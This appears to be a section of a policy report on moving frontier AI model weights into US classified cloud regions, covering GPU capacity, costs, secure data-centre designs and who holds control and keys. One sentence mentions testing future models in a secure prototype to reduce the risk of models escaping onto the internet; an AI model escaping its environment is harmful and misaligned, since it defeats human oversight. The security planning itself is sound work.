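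The authorizing official then has to judge the system itself, which is easier with a small team, a single model and no outside users than it would be for a commercial service. The arrangement lasts only as long as the government has a reason for it, since DCSA can end a company's clearance when the company no longer needs access to classified information. If approval took 18 to 24 months, as it used to, the developer would probably have trained a better model by the time the first was allowed in, so it would make more sense to apply for a future model.

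## How much GPU capacity classified regions have

Once the government lets a developer into a classified region, the developer needs enough GPUs there to make the move worthwhile. Amazon and Microsoft have announced which types of chip they offer in their classified regions, but not how many they have installed. Outsiders have to judge capacity from officials' complaints about shortages and from plans for new buildings.

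### The chips in place now

Most of the announced chips come from NVIDIA, which typically releases a new one every year. The H200 followed the H100 with more memory, and the Blackwell generation came next.

| Chip | Region | Announced | Memory in an eight-GPU server |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | AWS Secret | August 2024 | 640 GB |
| L4 | AWS Secret | February 2025 | 192 GB |
| H200 | Azure Government Secret and Top Secret | December 2025 | 1,128 GB |
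| Blackwell B200 | AWS GovCloud (US-West), which is not classified | May 2026 | 1,440 GB |

AWS (2024) announced H100s for training and running large models, and AWS (2025) added the L4, a smaller chip for lighter work. Microsoft announced H200s in *Unlocking New Possibilities* (2025). The providers may also have installed chips they never announced.

A model has to fit into memory before it can run. A two-terabyte model needs at least four of the H100 servers or two of the H200 servers, plus some working memory. A handful of servers could therefore run one copy of a frontier model, though perhaps not quickly or for many people.

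Classified regions get new chips about a year after commercial regions do. Amazon's commercial customers could rent H100s from July 2023, 13 months before the Secret region had them. Even GovCloud, which holds no classified information, got B200s a year after the commercial regions did (AWS, 2026). By the time Microsoft brought H200s to its classified clouds, according to NVIDIA, AWS was offering commercial customers the GB300, an improved version of Blackwell. On that comparison, the classified regions were one generation behind.

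New models reach classified regions much faster than new chips do. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT 5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* records that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was in both of Microsoft's classified clouds by mid-January 2026. That was about a month after the model's public release. Someone can carry a model into a region on a drive, whereas a new generation of chips may need different power and cooling.

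Two of the providers' figures describe how large a deployment can be, not how many GPUs any government region contains. Microsoft says that deployments of its H200 servers can grow to thousands of GPUs, and AWS says that its B200 servers can join clusters of tens of thousands. Microsoft also says that it is expanding its GPU capacity in both the Secret and Top Secret clouds.

Google's capacity is harder to compare because its air-gapped product can run in a customer's own building. Each such customer has only the chips it bought, so there may be no large shared region for a developer to join. Google also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. According to TradingPedia's *US Officials Talk AI Capacity With Google CEO Pichai* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report, the government doesn't allow some TPUs in certain classified environments and is looking for ways to approve them faster.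 A developer whose software is tuned for TPUs might have to adapt it to run its model well in a region with only NVIDIA chips.

### What officials say about shortages

Government agencies do not have enough of the newest chips. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report from May, says the shortage had kept the CIA, the NSA and other agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks. Those versions required NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell superchip, which combines GPUs with a CPU and needs a lot of electricity and special liquid cooling. The agencies run their classified models mainly on AWS, and in past years they had not budgeted enough for suitable buildings.

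The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion, which still needed the consent of Congress, and moved $800 million from other purposes to buy capacity sooner. Even if Congress had consented immediately, there would have been a significant delay, because companies can't quickly convert their commercial data centres for classified work.

The report relies on unnamed officials, and the White House attacked the leak without directly denying the shortage. The chip announcements fit the officials' account, since none is for a Grace Blackwell chip in a classified region. The defence department's head of AI, Cameron Stanley, also said publicly that month that "compute is a bottleneck", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. He said the department was looking for more capacity at every classification level.

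Four days after the original *Times* report, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote to the leaders of Congress asking for a government-controlled supply of chips, data centres, energy and operators, which he compared to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. Lehane's main argument is that models improve within months, while the computing capacity to run them takes much longer to build. That argument doesn't depend on OpenAI's interests, although the company would gain from such a reserve because the agencies need new chips to run its newest models.

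Anthropic's Mythos runs more efficiently on Grace Blackwell chips but can also run on the previous generation, which is partly why the White House let the NSA keep using it. A developer that expects to put a model in a classified region should check early that it will run on the chips already there.

### Amazon's 1.3-gigawatt programme

In November 2025 Amazon said that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for the US government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity to its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. It planned to start construction in 2026. The new data centres will contain both NVIDIA chips and Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Agencies will be able to train and adapt models there, and run Claude and other companies' models.

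Amazon didn't say how it would divide the capacity among the three tiers, or where it would build. The division matters because a developer that wants a classified region can't use capacity built for GovCloud. Part of the capacity will also go to simulations and other scientific computing.

Amazon's later announcements don't mention construction, though it may have begun. Infobae's *AWS invertirá USD 1.000 millones para llevar inteligencia artificial a la seguridad* (2026) reports that in June 2026 AWS was still describing the programme as a recently announced expansion.

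In late August 2026 Amazon and NVIDIA announced a second plan. They said they would build "AI factories" for the US government, with 100,000 GPUs on AWS infrastructure for work at IL6 and above, which excludes GovCloud. Amazon didn't say where or when it would install these GPUs, or whether they count towards the 1.3 gigawatts.

ExecutiveBiz's *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* describes the government GPUs as part of a wider expansion, in which AWS will add two million NVIDIA GPUs worldwide in 2027 and 2028. If so, commercial customers would get nearly all of the new chips, and classified work would get 5 percent. That would still be a very large increase for the classified regions if they now hold only thousands of GPUs.

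### The comparison with a frontier data centre

In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. Amazon's programme is larger in total, but it covers three tiers that can't share work freely. An equal split would give each tier about 433 megawatts, less than half of Colossus 2's capacity. AWS runs two regions in each tier, so an equal split among all six would give each region about 217 megawatts.

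A rack of 72 Grace Blackwell GPUs draws roughly 120 kilowatts, or about 1.7 kilowatts per GPU. Cooling, storage and other equipment add to that, so the table assumes two kilowatts per GPU for the whole data centre.

| Capacity | Power | GPUs at 2 kW each | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, operating now | 946 MW | 473,000 | 100% |
| Amazon's whole programme | 1,300 MW | 650,000 | 137% |
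| One tier, if Amazon divides it equally | 433 MW | 217,000 | 46% |
| One of six regions, if Amazon divides it equally | 217 MW | 108,000 | 23% |
| The 100,000 GPUs for IL6 and above | 200 MW | 100,000 | 21% |

These figures are rough. Newer chips draw more power and do more work, so a data centre of the same size would hold fewer of them. At three kilowatts per GPU, the whole programme would hold about 433,000 GPUs. Amazon didn't say whether its 1.3 gigawatts includes cooling, and if it doesn't, the programme would hold somewhat more GPUs than the table shows. The equal division is an assumption, and Amazon could put most of the new capacity in a single Top Secret region.

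The table also compares Amazon's planned capacity with a machine that already exists. Other companies will have built larger data centres by the time Amazon finishes, so the classified regions would probably be smaller relative to the frontier than the table suggests. But the programme is large by the standards of ordinary data centres. heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies* puts a typical large one at 50 to 100 megawatts, so Amazon's programme equals 13 to 26 of them.

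### What storage, service, research and training require

Storing a finished model doesn't require GPUs. Two terabytes of weights fit on ordinary drives, so any classified region could hold them today. The developer would occasionally want a few GPU servers to check that the stored copy still works.

Serving a limited group of cleared users needs little more. Stanley said that military users of Maven, a system that helps choose targets, used 894 million tokens a day in automated workflows during the 2026 war with Iran, or about 10,000 a second. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the upper end of RAND's 2024 estimate, the computing would cost about $4,500 a day. That would rent fewer than 100 GPUs at two dollars or more an hour. The cost per token varies a lot between models, but even if this estimate is ten times too low, a classified region with a few thousand GPUs could serve these users.

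Classified regions can run short of GPUs even when the average load is small, because use comes in bursts, each classified network needs its own GPUs, and a model that requires Grace Blackwell chips can't run on spare H100s. Stanley was also worried about growth, and the token count covers only one kind of work. A commercial service has far more users than any classified region could handle. Anthropic has had outages and at times has rationed Claude at peak hours, even though it rents from several of the largest cloud companies.

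It is hard to estimate how many GPUs internal research needs, because researchers will use almost any number a company gives them. They train variants, test ideas that mostly fail and run the model on large sets of problems. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that even Noam Shazeer, a researcher whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back, told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's share of computing in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. A developer that moved all its research into a classified region would have the same arguments over far fewer GPUs.

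An AI developer could move only the experiments that need the most dangerous weights into a classified region. Testing a model for hazardous abilities or studying its internal workings may need hundreds or thousands of GPUs, which a region might have to spare. Research on new training methods often doesn't need the newest model, so it could stay outside, although the methods would then have less protection.

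Training a frontier model takes the most GPU capacity. Suppose a run uses 100,000 GPUs for 90 days, or nine million GPU-days. A classified region with 5,000 GPUs of the same speed would need 1,800 days, almost five years, and a region's older chips would take longer. After Amazon's expansion, one of the six regions in the table could finish the run in about 83 days, but only if every government customer gave up the new GPUs for that whole time.

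Post-training falls between the two extremes. It turns a raw model into a useful one by training it further on examples and on tasks with checkable answers. A developer could train the raw model on its commercial cluster, then move it into the region for post-training. The region would protect the finished model, but someone who stole the raw model from the commercial cluster could finish it with enough skill and computing power.

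### Why several smaller sites count for less in training

The total number of GPUs matters most when the work splits into independent pieces. Users' questions are independent of each other, so six regions can serve six times as many people as one. Many experiments are also independent.

Training requires an extremely fast network between GPUs because they have to work in sync. Each GPU uses a portion of the data to calculate how the weights should change, and the GPUs combine their results before starting the next step. The combined changes can be as large as the model. When the model is too big for one server, the GPUs also exchange intermediate results within each step.

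The network within a region is fast enough for training, but a link between distant regions could slow a run down. Each of Microsoft's H200 servers can exchange 3.2 terabits per second with its neighbours, so a thousand of them have 3,200 terabits per second in total. If a developer split a training run between two distant regions joined by an encrypted link of one terabit per second, sending one terabyte of model updates across it would take eight seconds. If this happened at every step, and each step would otherwise take eight seconds, the run could take twice as long.

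Developers can avoid much of this loss by compressing the changes, combining them less often, or sending one set while the GPUs calculate the next. Companies already spread training runs over several sites. But they need fast links between those sites, and their engineers must be able to change how the network behaves, which is harder in a region that the provider runs under government rules. The Task Force's draft SL5 standard also rules out network links between weight enclaves at different facilities.

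Amazon didn't choose its sites with training in mind either. According to AWS, the second Secret region brings computing closer to users in the western United States and lets customers keep working if the first region fails. Both are reasons to build the regions far apart, and a backup region has to keep some capacity free in case the other goes down. A developer can't make up the shortfall with capacity from other tiers, because connecting GovCloud to a classified region would defeat the separation that makes the region worth using.

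### CoreWeave, Leidos and the argument about clearance

CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in renting GPUs to AI developers, could become another source of classified GPUs besides Amazon and Microsoft. In July 2026, it announced a plan with the defence contractor Leidos to offer its platform in SCIF-accredited data centres. CoreWeave would supply the computing, storage and networking, while Leidos would support accreditation, handle cyber operations and adapt the platform to each agency's needs, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos, CoreWeave Partner on Secure AI for National Security Missions*. The service would cover both training and running models.

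An AI developer that already rents from CoreWeave would find the platform familiar, and CoreWeave has plenty of experience with large training clusters. But the intended customers are the defence department and the intelligence agencies, so the developer would still need a government-related reason to use the platform.

The two companies have not yet signed the final agreements. According to a CoreWeave filing quoted in The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026), deployment will follow "mission requirements and federal appropriation priorities", meaning it depends on what agencies ask for and what Congress funds.

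The Next Web argues that clearance, not chips, is the constraint on such a service. CoreWeave had more than one gigawatt of active power in the first quarter of 2026 and contracts for more than 3.5 gigawatts, so it has GPUs to spare for a small classified service. It lacks accredited buildings for them and cleared people to run them.

Agencies are short of GPUs inside accredited buildings with enough power and liquid cooling, and money alone can't provide those quickly. This shortage is a good explanation of why CoreWeave needs Leidos. It also fits the *Times* account of agencies waiting for new chips while thousands of suitable machines were running in commercial data centres that can't hold classified data.

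But chips are harder to get than the argument implies. According to figures from the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Hindustan Times, the cost of renting H100s on a one-year contract rose 60 percent in a year, although the chip was by then several years old. Some suppliers have cancelled announced data centres or built much smaller ones than they promised. Commercial customers would have paid well for any GPU that goes into a classified building.

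How much clearance limits a developer also depends on what the developer wants to do. The Next Web is right about storing weights or serving a model to a small group, because a region needs only a modest number of GPUs for this and the hard part is getting permission to use them. For training, capacity would still be a limit even if officials approved everything at once. The Next Web expects CoreWeave's classified business to be "tiny" beside the rest of the company, and even Amazon's programme, the largest announced, would probably give each tier far less capacity than Colossus 2.

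### Competing with government users

A developer would also have to share the regions with the agencies they exist to serve, whose demand is growing. The defence department used to rely on Anthropic's models alone for its classified work, but it is now replacing them with models from several companies. Its research chief, Emil Michael, said in September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael's main aim is to have several models available, because the leading company changes so often.

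A server has to keep a model's weights in memory to answer quickly, so a GPU holding ChatGPT can't also hold Grok. Running four large models for the same number of users therefore takes more GPUs than running one, unless all four are busy enough to fill their servers.

The intelligence agencies are moving more work into the same regions. AWS has offered them up to $1 billion in credits for moving work to its cloud, under a programme that runs to October 2030. Much of that work will be ordinary computing that needs no GPUs, but CIA analysts already use language models to translate and to find overlooked intelligence. Defence contractors are also new users, through the Secret Cloud for Industry. Infobae describes their environment as physically and logically isolated on the infrastructure that the defence department uses. If that means separate servers, contractors may have their own pool of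 GPUs. A separate pool would protect them from surges in the agencies' demand, but it might be small.

An official choosing between a military operation and a developer's research would choose the operation. Network use on the military's systems quadrupled during the war with Iran, according to Stanley. A developer that relied on spare GPUs could lose them in a crisis, which is also when foreign spies might try hardest to steal its model. Stored weights would be unaffected, and a small service might keep running on a few reserved servers, but a training run that lost half its GPUs would slow down or stop.

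The agencies' demand also helps the developer, because it is funding the expansion. No provider would build hundreds of megawatts of accredited capacity just for a few AI companies that want to protect their weights. Once the buildings exist, a developer could pay the provider to add racks for its exclusive use. The developer would not have to compete with other customers for those GPUs, but it would have to wait for an accredited hall with enough power and cooling, as the agencies are doing now.

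## Time and cost compared with building a new secure data centre

If a developer has to wait for a new accredited hall anyway, it might do better to build its own site. It has four main options: rent space in an existing classified region, pay a provider to extend one, build a small site that only runs trained models, or build a full site that also trains them. The table gives rough times and costs for each. The times are estimates for a developer that has no clearance yet, and some of the costs are calculated from published figures.

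| Route | Time until the developer could use it | Cost | What it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space in an existing region | One to two years, or longer; months for a developer with clearances | At least $14 million a year per 1,000 GPUs | Stored models and a small service |
| An extension of a region | Two to four years | About $385 million for 10 megawatts, or 5,000 GPUs | The same, plus tests and some research on a dangerous model |
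| A small inference site | One to three years | $37–50 million for a pilot, $277–345 million for a larger site | Trained models with a limited group of users |
| A full secure training site | Three years or more | Tens of billions of dollars | Models from the first checkpoint onwards |

### How long government regions take to open

Amazon's history of its government regions lists when they opened, including Top Secret-East in 2014 and Secret-West in 2025, but not when the company signed the contracts or started work. The opening dates alone don't show how long either project took. Amazon's two Secret regions opened eight years apart, probably more because of demand than construction.

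Azure Government Secret was still awaiting accreditation 18 months after Microsoft announced it, and Microsoft must have started work before the announcement. A provider that extends an accredited region should be quicker, because its staff are already cleared and officials already know its designs. But it still has to find power, construct the building and get it approved.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), large commercial sites in the United States take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. Amazon planned to start building its 1.3-gigawatt government programme in 2026. If it started in the middle of the year and construction took as long as at those sites, it would finish between mid-2027 and early 2030, and accreditation could add more time. The individual buildings will probably be much smaller than a gigawatt,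 so some may open earlier.

Epoch AI's range may be too optimistic, since the one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. In November 2025, Epoch expected Colossus 2 and four other sites to pass one gigawatt by July 2026. In September 2026, Epoch still ranked Colossus 2 first, at about 946 megawatts, so apparently none of the five had passed one gigawatt.

Moving a model to a classified network can be quick when the building, the computer and the cleared staff already exist. Los Alamos National Laboratory had o3 running on such a network about three months after OpenAI delivered the weights.

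### Waiting for electricity

For most new data centres, the longest wait is for power. Carnegie Endowment (2026) built a financial model of competing data centre locations and found that the time needed to get power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt site in the United States more than $500 million over its life.

Jensen Huang, who runs NVIDIA, puts the cost of delay much higher than Carnegie does. According to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*, he said that a one-gigawatt site could bring in about $40 billion a year, so a three-month delay would push back about $10 billion in revenue. Carnegie's figure is the better guide because Huang sells the equipment and was counting revenue, not profit. Neither figure applies to a developer that only wants to protect an unreleased model. That developer loses no sales by waiting,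 but its weights stay on ordinary servers until the new site is ready.

A private secure site would have the same trouble getting power as any other data centre. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress think tank, cites a government finding that new transmission lines take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build. It also reports that New York has paused permits for new hyperscale data centres and that Texas has halted new grid approvals pending an audit. These obstacles apply mainly to large sites, and a site that draws only a few megawatts can often use an existing connection.

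Some government land has both guards and power. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) assessed 17 Department of Energy sites, two private data centres and three retired power plants. Most had moderate potential. Two of the highest-scoring sites, Pantex in Texas and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri, belong to the nuclear weapons programme. RAND found that reusing existing infrastructure was the key to meeting AI's demand for power, which favours sites like these over empty land.

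NVIDIA says its DSX POD, which suppliers assemble and test before delivery, can cut deployment at a prepared site from six months to as little as 14 days. Units should be available in early 2027. Fewer people would have to work inside a secure hall, but the developer would have to trust the factories more.

### The Task Force's dates

The SL5 Task Force doesn't expect developers to operate at SL5 immediately. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to have the option by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, gives the activation period as three to six months on one page and one to three months in its staff profile *Lisa Thiergart*. Six months is the safest figure for planning because it is the longest.

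All three figures are measured from the day a developer decides, and apply only if the slow work is already done. Chip designers need years to add security features, and buildings and staff vetting also have to be in place. So the Task Force is asking developers to spend money now on something they may never use.

A classified region could provide a similar option, but a developer without a clearance couldn't get into one within six months of an emergency, so it would have to arrange admission, install its software and rehearse the transfer beforehand. If it started in October 2026 and approval took the 18 to 24 months that AWS says is common for new technology, it would be ready between April and October 2028, or later if the clearance itself was slow. The Task Force wants its own option ready at about the same time, so the region isn't clearly faster for a newcomer. Its advantage is that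 it already exists, whereas the Task Force's plan depends on chips that manufacturers may not deliver in time. But the region provides less security than the Task Force wants.

Developers that already have classified contracts could finish much sooner, provided that their officials allowed commercial weights into the region at all.

The dates matter because the Task Force is concerned with developers approaching fully automated AI research. Thiergart and colleagues describe such a developer as the main user of SL5, with models worth more for the work they do inside the company than for what customers pay. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the current path, developers will probably fully automate AI research before they reach SL5. Such a developer would need a great many GPUs in a secure place, which rented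 space in a region or a small inference site is unlikely to provide.

### Cost per gigawatt

Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. Estimates for commercial data centres range from $30 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI puts a typical site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The total cost is about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, which includes electricity for cooling and other overheads.

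Other estimates of the cost per gigawatt include different things. The broker Bernstein estimated about $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), at a time when NVIDIA's own figure was $50 billion to $60 billion. The latest figure from NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is $50 billion, including land and power. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Foxconn, a large server manufacturer, estimates up to $47 billion for sites with NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

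| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's government programme | About $38 billion at most | Classified and unclassified regions, with several kinds of chip |
| Epoch AI | $44 billion | Server power only |
| Epoch AI | About $30 billion | Power for the whole facility |
| Bernstein | About $35 billion | Grace Blackwell racks |
| Huang | $50 billion | Everything, including land and power |
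| Foxconn | Up to $47 billion | Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation |

Amazon's cost per gigawatt is 28 percent above Epoch's figure if the gigawatt refers to the whole facility's power, and 13 percent below it if it refers to server power alone. Amazon didn't say which it meant, so its figure doesn't show whether classified capacity costs extra. Its programme also covers GovCloud and uses Amazon's own chips, which may cost it less than NVIDIA's. These differences could easily hide a security premium of several billion dollars per gigawatt.

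Still, the security premium is limited because most of the money goes to chips, which cost about the same in any building. Epoch estimates that everything except the computing hardware accounts for $14 billion of a site's $44 billion cost. If security doubled that part, the whole site would cost 32 percent more. Bernstein's breakdown, which assigns $2.5 million of each rack's $5.9 million cost to physical infrastructure, gives 42 percent. Doubling is only an illustration, as nobody has published the real premium.

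The yearly premium would be smaller because buildings last longer than servers. In a separate model, Epoch AI spreads the cost of each asset, with interest, over its working life. The yearly cost is 24 percent of the purchase price for servers and 13 percent for buildings, so an extra $14 billion in construction would add about $1.8 billion a year. That is about a fifth of the $8.5 billion that Epoch estimates a gigawatt of commercial data centre capacity costs each year in total. The developer would also have to pay for extra guards, vetted staff and security checks, and for shielding the racks if it wanted to meet the Task Force's draft.

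At Epoch's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt commercial site costs about $3 billion. Doubling every cost except hardware would add nearly $1 billion, and on Carnegie's estimate a two-year delay costs about the same. A company that would otherwise sell the capacity should therefore be willing to pay a good deal for a secure site that opens sooner.

### Rents and credits

Amazon's announcement of its government programme doesn't include a rental price, but the cost of running a commercial data centre gives a minimum for it. Epoch AI estimates that each megawatt of server power costs its owner $8.5 million a year, including hardware, building, electricity and staff. A megawatt runs about 600 Grace Blackwell GPUs, so each GPU costs about $14,000 a year, or $1.60 an hour if customers rent it around the clock. A classified region would have to charge more to cover the cost of isolation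 and cleared staff.

The difference in cost hardly matters for a small service. A hundred GPUs would cost their owner $1.4 million a year in a commercial data centre, and renting them at five times that price would still cost little compared with what a frontier developer spends on training. For 1,000 GPUs, the commercial cost is about $14 million a year.

The hourly figure depends on how long the owner keeps the servers. Epoch's figure of $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt would rise to about $13 billion if the owner replaced them every three years and fall to $7 billion if it kept them for seven. Classified regions get new chips late and might save money by keeping them longer, but a developer with a frontier model will usually want newer chips.

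AWS has offered credits, which are discounts on its own services, to two groups of government-related customers. The larger offer is $1 billion for intelligence agencies. According to MeriTalk, it covers "qualified workloads" that the agencies move to AWS under their existing contract. An AI developer can't claim these credits, but it might benefit indirectly if an agency used them to run the developer's model and AWS accepted the work as a migration.

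AWS offers up to $20 million in credits over three years, shared among contractors that join the Secret Cloud for Industry. Software vendors and federally funded research centres are also eligible, so a cleared AI developer might qualify. The whole sum would pay for about 17 months of 1,000 GPUs at commercial cost. AWS intends the credits to help customers test classified work and put it into production. They might pay for a trial, but they would do little to reduce the cost of keeping a model there for years.

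### RAND's inference data centre

A developer that needs only a few hundred or a few thousand GPUs could build a site for them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for an SL5 site that protects trained models during inference.

RAND's design divides the site into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, hardware that passes data in only one direction. With one diode for questions and another for answers, an attacker who sent in malicious data couldn't read anything back through the same link, and nobody could send commands in through the answer link. Weights could still leak out slowly, disguised as answers, so the site would also need to control what passes through the outbound diode.

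Engineers formally verify the protocols that carry data between the separate parts, which means they write down exactly what each protocol should do and prove mathematically that the design does it. Proofs are much easier for small, simple systems, which is one reason RAND keeps features to a minimum. But a proof doesn't show that the engineers thought of every attack or that a factory built the part as designed.

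A RAND researcher and a consultant had set out similar choices a few months earlier in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026). They started from the losses they wanted to prevent and removed every step and feature the site could do without. Their design has fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, tight limits on what enters the building and very few people inside. Users have to accept delayed answers and a service that isn't always available.

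Comer and Young concluded that an approach they called "general purpose + controls" has "limited upside." A classified cloud region fits that description fairly well because it offers a wide range of ordinary services and surrounds them with security controls. Their slides give little evidence for the conclusion, but it is consistent with the difficulty of keeping a provider's administrators away from the weights. A special-purpose site has less software to attack and needs fewer administrators, but the region has the advantage that its buildings and guards already exist.

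A developer might combine the two approaches by placing a special-purpose machine in an accredited building and leaving out the cloud provider's software. The developer would still need the government's permission, and the provider would have to agree to host equipment that its own staff couldn't manage.

Fist and colleagues report that RAND assesses "with high confidence" that such a site could protect weights, algorithms and users' data for five years. They also report RAND's cost estimates, which are $37 million to $50 million for a proof-of-concept site and $277 million to $345 million for one large enough for an organisation's regular use. At Epoch's price for server power, the larger budget would buy about 3,800 to 4,700 GPUs in an ordinary data centre. A secure site would probably hold fewer, because some of the money would go to security.

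An extension of a classified region would cost about as much as a small private site. At Amazon's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a 10-megawatt extension with around 5,000 GPUs would cost roughly $385 million. Price therefore matters less in choosing between them than how much work each can do, how well each resists attack and how soon each can open.

RAND says that its site can use existing computing hardware and needs no research breakthroughs. This seems to contradict both RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was out of reach and the Task Force's view that today's GPUs fall short. Much of the difference is probably due to the site's restrictions. Fixed software and a nearly empty building leave an attacker with few ways to take control of the GPU's host machine, so the design depends less on the GPU's ability to shut out its host. The Task Force wants to protect places where researchers keep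 changing the code, which is much harder.

RAND's promise is also narrower than the Task Force's. RAND is confident about keeping the data secret and protecting it from tampering, whereas the draft SL5 standard also requires the system to stay available. An attacker might be able to disable RAND's site without stealing anything.

Nobody has yet publicly demonstrated such a site, and RAND recommends moving on to detailed design and prototypes. The SL5 attacker in the Task Force's draft has the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and could spend up to $1 billion on one operation, about three times the cost of building the larger site. A skilled government team therefore needs to test in practice whether RAND's confidence is justified before a developer relies on it. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because its restrictions rule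 out most other uses.

### Nevo's pilots and full sites

Nevo proposes small sites as a step towards much larger ones. He argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a top-priority state operation, and that such a facility is unlikely to appear without government support. He wants the government to begin with a feasibility study that would also consider converting existing government and commercial buildings.

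The defence or energy department would then run small pilot projects that support inference but not the main training run. Engineers would use them to test security equipment and train staff, and government clients could run sensitive work there. The pilots would also serve as "emergency" shelters for models found after training to need much stronger protection.

A classified cloud region is useful as an emergency shelter for model weights because a developer may not know how dangerous a model is until training ends. The shelter can't help if a spy has already copied the weights, and it needs spare GPUs of the right kind at short notice. If government work were already using all of a pilot's capacity, the pilot might have to turn a client away in an emergency, so somebody would need to decide beforehand whose work comes first.

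Fist and colleagues revived the idea in August 2026. They want the defence department, the intelligence agencies and research centres such as RAND to build a prototype at SL4 or SL5 that could receive highly sensitive weights from industry. Chips are the largest expense, so the government would save most of the cost if AI companies, chipmakers and cloud providers donated the hardware. Developers could also test future models there with less risk of the models escaping onto the internet.

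Nevo proposes following the pilots with full SL5 sites that cost tens of billions of dollars. At Epoch's price for a whole facility, $20 billion would pay for about 670 megawatts, before any extra spending on security. The government would own the sites and run them through public-private partnerships, much like the energy department's national laboratories. Nevo expects the wider effort to need two to three years of coordination across government. That timeline is ambitious given how long ordinary gigawatt sites take to build and how many agencies would be involved.

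Of the four routes, only a full site could reliably protect a frontier model from its first checkpoint and still give researchers enough GPUs to train the next one. But it is far too expensive and slow to build in response to an emergency. Pilots would let the government learn which parts of the design work before it commits that money, but if the pilots took three years and construction another three, the full site wouldn't open until the early 2030s.

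### What the government has planned

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use. They should be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors," according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. Those attackers are close to RAND's description of the SL5 attacker. But the plan is meant for agencies' own work, and a private developer with an unreleased model would need separate permission to use the data centres.

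The plan also recommends new technical standards for such sites. According to ANSI (2025), the US standards institute, the defence department, the intelligence community, the National Security Council and the commerce department's NIST are to lead that work with industry's help. A year later, the standards had reached only a first draft, by Guo and Tomlinson. NIST's (2026) agenda for a workshop on AI data centre security lists a talk by Thiergart on the SL5 overlay and another on a RAND standard for SL3, so the participants hadn't yet settled even the lower level.

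The Action Plan has had more visible effect on ordinary government capacity. Amazon says its $50 billion programme supports the plan's priorities, and the programme would add far more GPUs than RAND's pilot. But in its announcement, Amazon doesn't promise protection at SL4 or SL5, or space for developers to protect their own models.

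## Government control over models held in accredited infrastructure

A developer that puts its weights in a classified region, or in one of the high-security sites proposed for government, gives up some control over its model in return for protection. Control consists of custody of the machines, possession of the keys that decrypt the weights, the right to decide who uses the model, and the ability to see what they use it for. These can be held by different parties, so a developer might give up custody of the machines and still keep the keys.

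### Who controls what in a classified region

In the public examples, an agency uses a model through a cloud provider's service or on its own computer. A developer that rented a partition to protect its own weights would have more control. Nobody has publicly described such a case, so the table's column for it is partly guesswork.

| Control | Agency uses the model through a cloud service | Developer rents a partition for its own model |
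|---|---|---|
| Custody of the machines | The provider's cleared staff, in a building the government accredits | The same |
| Keys to the weights | Probably the provider | The developer, if it has cleared staff inside |
| Choice of users | The agency, within the contract | The developer, but only among people whom officials admit |
| Sight of use | The agency | The developer's cleared staff, and possibly the sponsoring agency |

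A provider with custody of a model can always stop it by switching off the servers, and the government can force the provider to do so by withdrawing the system's authorization. Neither has to read the weights to stop the model.

Reading the weights or making a usable copy of them requires the decryption keys. AWS lets agencies use their own keys to encrypt their data in its Top Secret service, but its announcement doesn't mention the keys to the weights. A service that loads a model on demand has to decrypt it, so the provider can probably use those keys at any time.

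Confidential computing could keep the decryption keys from the cloud provider, so its administrators could store and move the encrypted weights but not read them. It would also keep users' questions secret while the chip computes the answers, although today's GPUs provide only part of this protection. The provider could still turn off the machine, delete the weights or refuse to connect a user. It could also count the questions and measure the length of the answers. Encryption doesn't restrict what people ask, since the chip will compute an answer for anyone the service admits.

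The air gap also prevents a chip in the region from contacting the developer's offices to get its keys, so the developer would need a key server inside the region, run by its own cleared employees. But the developer could then shut down the model by withholding the keys, and the defence department has treated that possibility as a threat. An agency that relied on the model would probably refuse this arrangement. Splitting the key between the developer and the agency wouldn't help, since each could then stop the other from using the model.

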